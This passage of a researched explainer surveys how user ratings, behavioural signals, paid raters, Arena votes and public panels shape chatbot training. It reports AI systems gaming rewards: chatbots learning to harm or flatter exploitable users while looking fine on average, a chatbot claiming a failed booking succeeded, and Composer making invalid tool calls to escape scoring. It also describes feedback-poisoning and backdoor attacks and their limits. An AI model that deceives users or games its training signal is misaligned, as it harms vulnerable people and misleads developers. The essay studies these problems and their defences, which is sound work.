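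A group's share of the ratings matters a lot when every user gets the same kind of answer, but much less when a model can recognise whom it is talking to. The chatbot learned from the other 98% of users' ratings how to treat those users, not how to treat the exploitable 2%. Even ten times as much honest feedback from ordinary users would probably not have helped the exploitable users, because the highest-rated answer to them would still have been the harmful one.

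This behaviour barely shows up in averages. If 2% of users are exploitable and a chatbot harms all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations are fine. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Standard tests are even less likely to reveal the behaviour if their prompts don't contain the hints that trigger it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model on two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language.

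The remedies the researchers tried worked only partly. Making ordinary safety examples as much as 75% of the training data improved the therapy chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in a scenario where the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The chatbot trained with the filter tried to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it told them that the booking had succeeded.

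These are early results from small models. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, and the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers decided what the exploitable users would reward, and they admit that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted harm when such users exist and rate this way, but not how many real users are like this or whether any company's chatbot has learned to treat them differently.

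Later research supports some of the assumptions but hasn't settled the main question. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one of every 300 conversations with Claude, and conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to involve the risks they studied. Serious cases of distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Real users also sometimes approve of answers that may harm them. But the study observed conversations and didn't train a chatbot on them, so it can't show that training on ratings caused the higher risk for vulnerable users, who may ask for riskier things. Testing the main claim on a current model would require comparing its answers to users who differ only in their apparent vulnerability, before and after training on real ratings.

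### Training on what people do

Some developers train on what people do with the product instead of asking for ratings. This approach suits programming tools because a programmer has to do something with each suggestion.

Cursor, a code editor with AI features, offers one example. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will type next, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they turn this into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

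0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company releases a version, collects data on which suggestions users accept, and is ready for the next step of training within two hours. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers did the same amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected.

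Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are small, but the paper also reports that Cursor can repeat the process and release a new version every five hours.

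A model can also learn to avoid feedback if its training leaves out examples that receive none. Cursor's model Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. At first, Cursor's developers discarded any example with an invalid call, so these calls never counted against the model. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so kept it from being scored. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A chatbot trained only on answers that people rate could similarly learn to give answers too vague for anyone to bother with a thumbs-down, since those answers would not be penalised.

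In another case, Composer asked more and more clarifying questions because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. At Meta, training on hearts roughly halved the number of follow-up questions. Both changes came from how the developers calculated the reward, so they don't show that programmers like questions and Meta's users don't.

Users may also accept suggestions that aren't good. GitHub originally optimised Copilot, its programming assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company says in *The road to better completions* that it realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters programmers keep. This measure is closer to what programmers need, though code with a hidden bug can stay in a program for years.

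Behaviour is attractive as feedback mainly because nearly every active user supplies some. A user's influence then depends on how much they use the product, rather than on whether they like to click thumbs up or down. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, and someone who programs for ten hours generates far more of them than someone who fixes a web page once a week.

Suppose that 10% of users see 500 suggestions a day and the other 90% see 50. In every group of ten users, the one heavy user accepts or rejects 500 suggestions and the other nine accept or reject 450 in total. The heavy users therefore provide 53% of the training data, even though everyone responds to every suggestion they see. If the heavy users are professionals with large programs, the model will learn to make suggestions that suit large programs, and beginners will get them too.

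Measures of engagement can also give more weight to heavy users. Nie and colleagues judged their characters by breadth, which is roughly how regularly people use them, and depth, which is the average amount of use among people who use them at all. There is a limit to how much one person can add to breadth, but not to depth. Suppose that in a group of 100 users, 90 send 10 messages a week and 10 send 200. If the 10 heavy users start to send 240, the average rises by 14%, even though the other 90 have changed nothing. One of Meta's more successful versions raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18%. Most users may have chatted somewhat more, or a few may have chatted a great deal more, and we can't tell which from the two averages.

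Developers can limit the influence of heavy use. Meta capped each character at 3% of the conversations selected for training and adjusted the mix of languages and types of conversation. But someone who talks to 20 different characters could still supply a large share of the data. A more direct method would divide the weight of each action by the number of actions that user took, so that everyone counted equally. Cursor doesn't mention doing this in either of its posts. Its developers present learning from "specific populations" as an advantage, because it would let them adapt Composer to particular organisations. An organisation with its own version would not affect the versions that others use.

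People who find the suggestions annoying can turn them off, and then they drop out of the data. The terms of service exclude others, as they do for chatbots. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company planned to train on data from individual Copilot plans starting 24 April 2026 unless users opted out, but not on data from its business plans. GitHub did have some workplace data, though. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that tests with data from employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had already raised acceptance rates. Microsoft's programmers aren't a typical group either.

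### What holds a user signal in check

Other reward models can limit the influence of user feedback. For its AI characters, Meta relied mainly on a reward model trained on the judgments of paid annotators. Nie and colleagues used predictions of thumbs-up ratings, and of whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help pick the best of several candidate answers as a training example. The training therefore didn't keep pushing the chatbot towards whatever would raise its predicted thumbs-up ratings.

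Using paid judgments doesn't remove the danger of over-optimizing for them. A reward model based on users' conversations rated the twelfth version of Meta's chatbot above the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons, but a reward model based on conversations inside the company did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also started using far more emojis. The team treated the disagreement between the two reward models as a warning sign and has since tried to keep the win rate below 65%.

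A written specification can also limit the influence of user feedback by stating how a model should behave regardless of what users reward. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should act, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. But none of the release tests checked for sycophancy, so the rule did not affect the decision to release the update. Such a rule constrains training only if the developer turns it into a reward signal or a test that can stop a release.

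Release tests are the last safeguard, and fast training leaves less time for them. Cursor runs automated tests on each new version of Composer and doesn't release it if the results are significantly worse. Such tests catch known problems, but in the GPT-4o case they missed the flattery, and the warning before launch came from experts who had spent a long time talking to the model. A company that releases a new version every five hours can't have experts test each one for that long.

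## Malicious feedback and defences against it

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked like a young American woman, on Twitter. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours Tay was parroting its users, then began to generate racially and politically charged posts of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of Tay's users.

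Tay, often cited as proof that trolls can corrupt a chatbot, was manipulated through what users wrote to it, not through ratings. Some of its offensive posts only repeated users' words, which requires no learning. The developers of today's chatbots usually collect ratings over a period, filter them, train a new version and test it before release. A troll who gives an insult a thumbs-up therefore can't see the effect right away, and the developer has time to find the attack. But the delay also makes an attack harder to trace. Anyone could connect Tay's posts with the people goading it, whereas few would connect a chatbot's strange answer with ratings from months earlier.

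### What hostile users might want

An attacker may poison feedback to change a model's general character, for example to make it ruder or more partisan. The attacker's ratings then have to compete with everyone else's, because most conversations reveal something about the model's tone.

Another attacker may want to plant a single falsehood or flaw, such as a false claim about a rival company or an insecure pattern in the code that a model writes. This takes fewer ratings and is more profitable. Vandals only want to spoil the data, which they can do by clicking at random.

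Malicious feedback is well documented outside chatbots. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Bursztein advises developers to assume that people will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

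Ju and colleagues measured how much damage different kinds of bad feedback can do. They had simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe, and trained a small classifier on the labels. When all the users were honest, the classifier got 4% of cases wrong. When half the users gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it got 31% wrong. When that half instead gave random labels 80% of the time, it got 16% wrong, so careless users added almost half as many errors as malicious ones.

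It's harder to say how many real users are malicious. Paid workers judged 31% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. That is about 13% of all messages, but it doesn't measure how many users gave dishonest ratings.

### An attack from an ordinary account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person with an ordinary account could plant a false statement in a model. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, but cannot write the answers or directly alter the training data. This severely restricts the attacker, because the model itself must produce the false statement before the attacker can reward it.

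The main experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters and 2,000 training examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback. After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false answer, and also asked it open questions:

| What the attacker planted | False or insecure option chosen | Appeared in open answers |
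|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 65% (5% before) | No, the model kept its old answer |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No, the model kept its old answer |
| An insecure habit in code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% figure comes from the more effective of two versions of the attack; the other reached 51%. Scores on a short test of general ability barely changed, so a developer who ran only such tests would probably not notice the attack.

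The open answers matter most, because people rarely give a chatbot two options to choose from. At this size, the attack failed for the invented animal and the false news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the planted content appeared in 16% of open answers, but no competent developer would train on feedback that was half malicious. The result for code is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows with a new claim.

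The paper also contains much higher figures, 97% on the two-option questions and 93% on open ones. These come from putting the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. They show how much preference training can change the facts a model states, not how often a person with a thumbs-up button would succeed.

Most of the experiments trained the model on single votes. When the researchers trained it on pairs of answers, they reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. This looks much weaker than the main result, though they call it comparable. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar vulnerability in code assistants that learn from users' reactions to their suggestions.

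None of these researchers reports that malicious ratings have altered a current commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5, a commercial OpenAI model, to write the attacker's statement in about 43% of attempts, but that is only the first step of the attack. They trained only freely downloadable models on the malicious votes, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a planted falsehood about an obscure subject would look like an ordinary chatbot mistake.

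### Whether honest feedback dilutes an attack

If a few hostile people can influence a model because few others vote, the obvious defence is to get more honest people to vote. How well this works depends on what the attacker wants.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 honest ratings, 80% of which favour politeness, and hostile users add 10,000 votes for rudeness. The share favouring politeness falls to 73%. With a million honest ratings, split the same way, and still only 10,000 hostile votes, it would fall only to 79%.

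Now suppose the attacker wants the chatbot to repeat a lie about a small company, and casts 200 votes for it. If one honest rating in 100,000 concerns that company, the first 100,000 honest ratings contain a single vote on the subject. A million contain ten, so the attacker still has 95% of the votes that matter. Honest users would have to cast 20 million ratings just to draw level. (All of these numbers are invented.)

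Honest votes on such a subject may be unreliable too. People usually ask about a company because they don't know the answer, so a user who reads the lie may well give it a thumbs-up for being clear and quick.

Hillel and colleagues tried different mixtures of malicious and ordinary feedback for the false financial news. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, up from 34% before any attack. The researchers suggest that the ordinary feedback did little to cancel the attacker's because it concerned other matters.

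Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It examined pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text before anyone adjusts it to human preferences. They planted documents that trained models to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. In models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

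The researchers then repeated the test on fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on example answers. They increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and success still depended mainly on how many malicious examples there were. This brings the finding closer to user feedback, but there are three gaps:

- The attackers in this study wrote the whole example, while a user can only vote on what the model has written.
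- The harmful behaviour appeared only after a special phrase. Clean data contains no examples of how to respond to the phrase, so it can't contradict the attacker. A chatbot's general tone is a different matter, because nearly every honest rating says something about it.
- When the researchers continued pretraining on clean text, one of their attacks slowly weakened.

So the study gives a good reason to count malicious ratings on narrow subjects instead of calculating their share of all ratings. It doesn't show that 250 thumbs-up clicks would corrupt a commercial chatbot, and nobody has published how many it would take.

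### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can contribute. Bursztein recommends capping the number of reports per user or giving each further report from the same user less weight. With a cap of ten ratings, an attacker who needs 200 has to run 20 accounts. The cap also limits honest people who rate a lot, and in online reviews, frequent reviewers gave less extreme ratings than others did.

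People use fake accounts to get round rate limits, and Bursztein blames the widespread use of these limits for the busy trade in such accounts. A company can make accounts harder to get, for instance by requiring a phone number, as the social network X does for the volunteers in its fact-checking scheme. But stricter checks also exclude legitimate contributors, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) note in *Gaming Consensus*, a study of that scheme by researchers at Stanford and X.

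A developer can also look for accounts that behave oddly, such as fifty that always vote the same way on the same subjects. But because most raters are honest, even a good detector can flag more honest people than hostile ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 raters are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. If the developer removes every flagged account, it removes 900 hostile raters and 1,980 honest ones. The honest ones might include students in the same class, whose accounts looked coordinated because they all rated the same homework answer.

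Ju and colleagues found that it helps to judge users by all of their labels together. They trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and removed users whose labels differed from the predictions too often. They also removed individual labels that differed from the predictions. This cut the error from 31% to 12% when half of the users were trolls, and raised it only from 4% to 5% when everyone was honest. With the trolls present, though, only 54% of the removed examples were mislabelled.

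None of Ju and colleagues' methods worked against users who sent only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all as safe. Most of the filters increased the error rate, from 21% with no filter to between 28% and 38%. The researchers think this may be partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that sort. The lie about the small company presents the same difficulty, since a filter that compares votes with other votes can't do much when none of them are honest.

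Disagreement with predictions based on the majority is an unreliable test of honesty, because honest people with minority opinions will also disagree. A strict filter would therefore remove some of the users a developer most needs to hear from.

Developers can also rely on people they have reason to trust. Bursztein suggests testing each new version on a "golden dataset", a fixed set of carefully checked cases that it has to get right before release, and comparing it with the old version on the same traffic. Both should catch a broad change in behaviour, but they are less likely to catch one planted falsehood, because nobody can write a test question about every small company. Trusted raters can judge new answers as well, but that shifts the influence to a small group chosen by the developer.

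Human reviewers could also read the rated conversations. At a minute each, 100,000 conversations would take one person about ten months of full-time work, which a large company could afford. Reading a sample is cheaper but less reliable. If 200 of the 100,000 were malicious, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about two. The reviewer would also have to recognise the lie, and users may not want strangers reading their chats.

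For narrow attacks, the most direct defence is to hold back ratings on a subject until enough people have rated it. A developer might require votes from 50 separate accounts before it trains on a subject. The 200 votes from one attacker would then have no effect, but nor would honest ratings from the only 30 people who use the chatbot in a particular language. Because the rule excludes all small groups, including honest ones, it makes the feedback even less representative.

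Developers can do without ratings on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as doing arithmetic or writing code that must pass tests, because they can train on the result of the check. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker then has no ratings to corrupt. This defence isn't available for tasks such as writing a letter of condolence, because no program can check the letter's quality in the same way.

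### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, X's fact-checking scheme, volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough people "from different points of view" rate it as helpful, so a large group that always votes together can't publish a note by itself. Meta has adopted the same core method.

Neither company has to ask people about their politics. Meta's *Community Notes* gives the example of three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes on football as helpful, and Maria rates all five as unhelpful. Alex and Harshita probably have similar views on football that differ from Maria's.

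The calculation treats each rating as a number, 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and predicts it as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this user rates notes. The user's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's is *f*ₙ, both on a single scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. When the two have the same sign, their product is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The note's helpfulness, *i*ₙ, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and a note generally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40 to appear.

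Suppose 90 people at −1 on the scale all rate a note as helpful and 10 people at +1 all rate it as unhelpful. If helpful counts as 1 and unhelpful as 0, the ordinary average is 0.9. The calculation in effect draws a straight line through the two groups' averages, 1 and 0, and takes its height at the midpoint, 0.5. (This leaves out μ, *i*ᵤ and the penalty.) If another 900 people from the first group rate the note as helpful, the ordinary average rises to 0.99, but the height at the midpoint is still 0.5.

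The drawback is that most notes are not shown. In X's data up to January 2025, only 7.9% of notes had the status "helpful", and 88% were still waiting for more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings that resembled the real ones. Even when every rater was honest, the algorithm failed to publish more than 40% of the helpful notes.

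The algorithm also turned out to be fragile in a simulation. It removes raters whose votes often differ from its decisions, which worked well while bad raters were rare. But when about 12% of raters consistently voted against helpful notes, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter stopped identifying them as bad raters. No helpful notes were published after that, even though the bad raters hadn't coordinated with each other. The 12% figure isn't a prediction for the live system, where X has further safeguards.

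A coordinated group can also fake disagreement. The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so accounts under one person's control can build histories that make them look like opponents. Selvam and colleagues estimated from X's data that fewer than ten ratings from such accounts could push as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They studied only the core calculation, without X's other protections against abuse.

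X has since added a check that resembles the random sample described earlier and lets ordinary users keep rating as before. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that X asked people to give, and blocks the note if this score is too far from the one based on all ratings. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of its raters for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts.

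A chatbot developer could copy this check by asking randomly chosen users to rate particular answers and comparing their ratings with the volunteers'. The rest of the scheme would be harder to copy because X's data contains about 69 ratings per note, whereas usually only one person reads a given chatbot answer. The developer would have to show the same answers to many people, which raises the privacy problem again, or group answers that seem similar, though they may not be.

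Agreement between opponents is also a better test for disputed facts than for matters of taste. When both sides support a factual claim, that is a good sign that it's true, though not proof. But people who like short answers and people who like long ones can both be right about what they want. Testing for agreement also wouldn't have stopped the flattery in GPT-4o if people on both sides enjoy being flattered.

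## Paid raters, voting sites, recruited panels and AI graders

Besides collecting feedback from users who click a button, developers can pay people to judge answers, look at the results of public voting, recruit a panel that resembles the population, or have a language model grade answers. Each method gives different people a say in how the model behaves.

### Paid raters

A paid rater judges every answer the company sends, so the ratings don't depend on who feels like responding. But the company chooses the raters and writes their instructions.

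In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgments of about 40 contractors. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that the contractors mostly spoke English, that nearly all the training data was in English, and that OpenAI's researchers didn't think the group represented everyone who would use or be affected by their models.

The contractors still had a large effect. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, an older model with 175 billion. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it showed no significant improvement on two tests of gender and social bias. Forty people may be enough to teach a model to stick to a text, because nearly everyone wants that, but they are a poor guide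 to how it should talk about a subject like religion, on which people disagree.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies, including one by Santurkar and colleagues (2023), that found notable mismatches between the views of language models or their developers and those of large demographic groups. Raters may not be the cause, since a model also picks up opinions from its training text before anyone rates its answers.

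It's hard to check whether raters are the cause when so little is known about them. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) say that datasets of human feedback often come from small or biased samples of online workers or technology enthusiasts and include little information about them.

Any bias among paid raters may matter more than the same bias among users. In Meta's experiment, paid judgments carried more than three times as much weight as users' heart reactions. Paid raters also judge other people's conversations, so a rater can check a contract summary for invented clauses without knowing which clause the user was worried about.

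### Votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website launched in 2023 where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Its ranking influences press coverage, and a company may choose one candidate model over another for release because it has a clear lead.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model described earlier to find the scores that best fit all the votes. Ranking AI models by the share of votes they won would favor those often paired with weak opponents. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two.

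That prediction assumes that votes on different pairs are comparable. If programmers cast most of the votes comparing A with B, and people who want poems cast most of those comparing B with C, A's predicted lead over C may not be real.

Arena's voters choose to take part, as do people who click a thumbs-up. Kirk and colleagues describe them as a narrow community that asks mostly about programming and other practical tasks. The researchers applied the same ranking method to Arena's votes and to ratings from their own, more varied group. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with the more varied group, and some freely downloadable models did better. The two groups also talked about different things, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from who was voting.

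According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rankings from voting sites such as Arena seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model handles a long task with real consequences. Surge AI says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it examined. The company sells data labelling, so it has an interest in showing that volunteers are unreliable, and a vote it disagreed with isn't necessarily wrong.

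**Private testing.** In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

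Luck tends to inflate the best of many scores. If chance typically shifts a score by 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from chance.

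The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation gave a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another that it gave about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

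Arena also denies favouring anyone. It says that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any company can submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that since January 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. It promised that if more than 10 versions had been tested in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

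The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply, on Twitter, ignored the problem of companies discarding their lower scores. The provisional label partly addresses his complaint, but Arena still publishes results only for publicly available models, so readers can't see how the discarded versions scored.

When a company chooses the version of a model that Arena's voters like best, new votes correct for any luck in that version's score. They don't correct for the voters' particular preferences, because they come from the same kind of people. Arena considers this way of choosing useful because it helps companies find their best models, but that is true only to the extent that its voters want what other users want.

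Companies can also learn from the questions and votes their models receive on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues' figure rises to 38.6% if it includes models that anyone can download but that aren't fully open-source.

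The imbalance arises partly because Arena shows some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a small company. Arena says it shows the best models more often to make the site better for visitors.

Singh and colleagues tested the data's value by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. There was little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by a language model rather than by human voters. So the data helped the model with Arena's kind of questions, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would improve a model's position in Arena's ranking.

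**Rigged votes.** Hiding the models' names makes cheating harder, but a determined voter may identify a model by its style or by asking which company made it. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and a group adds 200 dishonest votes in its favour. Its share of wins rises to 53%, which raises its rating by about 22 points, more than the gap between the two identical Cohere models.

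However, the group can't choose which models it sees. If the model appears in 3.3% of comparisons, the group would need about 6,000 comparisons to see it 200 times. At 34%, it would need about 590, so the models Arena shows most often are the easiest to reach. But those models usually also have more honest votes, which dilute the dishonest ones.

### Recruited panels

Researchers can decide whom they want to hear from and recruit those people. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. The sample included groups of about 300 people from the UK and 300 from the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants chose their own questions, though the researchers asked for some about their values or controversial subjects. They rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without being given rules about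 what made an answer good. The sample still had too many white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English and did paid tasks online.

The researchers used these ratings to test whether the choice of raters makes other people worse off. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and calculated how well that model would suit everybody else.

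Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men picked worse models for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people seemed to pick slightly better models than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups.

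Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when an American participant saw it alongside three others. Choosing raters more carefully can't produce one model that most people like best if no such model exists. Participants were also choosing between finished models from 2023, whose answers were limited to about 50 words. Training a model on a group's ratings could have a larger or smaller effect.

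**Training on a panel.** In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did train models on the ratings. In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned to compare four versions of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary version. The second had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third was also adapted to each participant's own ratings. The fourth received a description of the participant in its instructions.

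| Version of the model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after a conversation, compared with the ordinary version (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the participant's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary version | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on the panel's combined ratings therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement that personal adaptation did, which is useful to a developer with few ratings per person. But some of the improvement came from length. The two trained versions wrote longer answers, and the odds that participants would choose an answer rose by a factor of about 1.6 with each extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the version trained on everyone's ratings had a much smaller advantage.

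The trained versions also flattered users more and acted more like a friend, according to an AI grader. Participants rated answers with these traits higher, after adjustment for length. So even a diverse panel may reward answers that don't serve its members well.

Recruitment doesn't remove self-selection either. About two-thirds of the original participants didn't return. Among those who did, the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in two years, so a panel of newcomers can become regular users. Even so, when shown the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

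**Rules from the public.** A developer can ask people to write rules instead of rating answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't select for race. Huang and colleagues also left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because their answers had caused problems in trial runs. This may have excluded a large part of the public, since only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

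Participants used Polis, an online tool for large group discussions, to vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, offensive statements and rules it couldn't train the chatbot to follow, such as one requiring it to report illegal activity.

To stop a majority from deciding everything, the team used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with different opinions. It then multiplied the shares of the two groups that agreed with a statement:

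consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

Suppose 95% of a group of 900 people agree with a statement, but only 30% of the other 100 do. Overall support is 88.5%, but the score is only 0.285 (0.95 × 0.30). The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The team chose this cut-off so that the public's rules would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own set.

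Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and one on its own rules. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules, so these results don't show how fully the model's behaviour reflects what the public asked for.

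OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar effort, which OpenAI used to revise the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each saw between 5 and 20 questions, ranked four answers to each one, and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English. OpenAI chose questions on which reasonable people might disagree.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80% of the time. That suggests broad support for the rules, but OpenAI notes that the model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

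Participants disagreed most with the Model Spec about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, including guidelines for political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It postponed others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also said that participants had judged each behaviour separately, without, for example, weighing erotica against child safety.

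This is a reasonable objection to following a survey blindly, but acting on it leaves the final decision with the company. OpenAI chose the questions, turned the answers into proposals and decided which to accept. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

### AI graders

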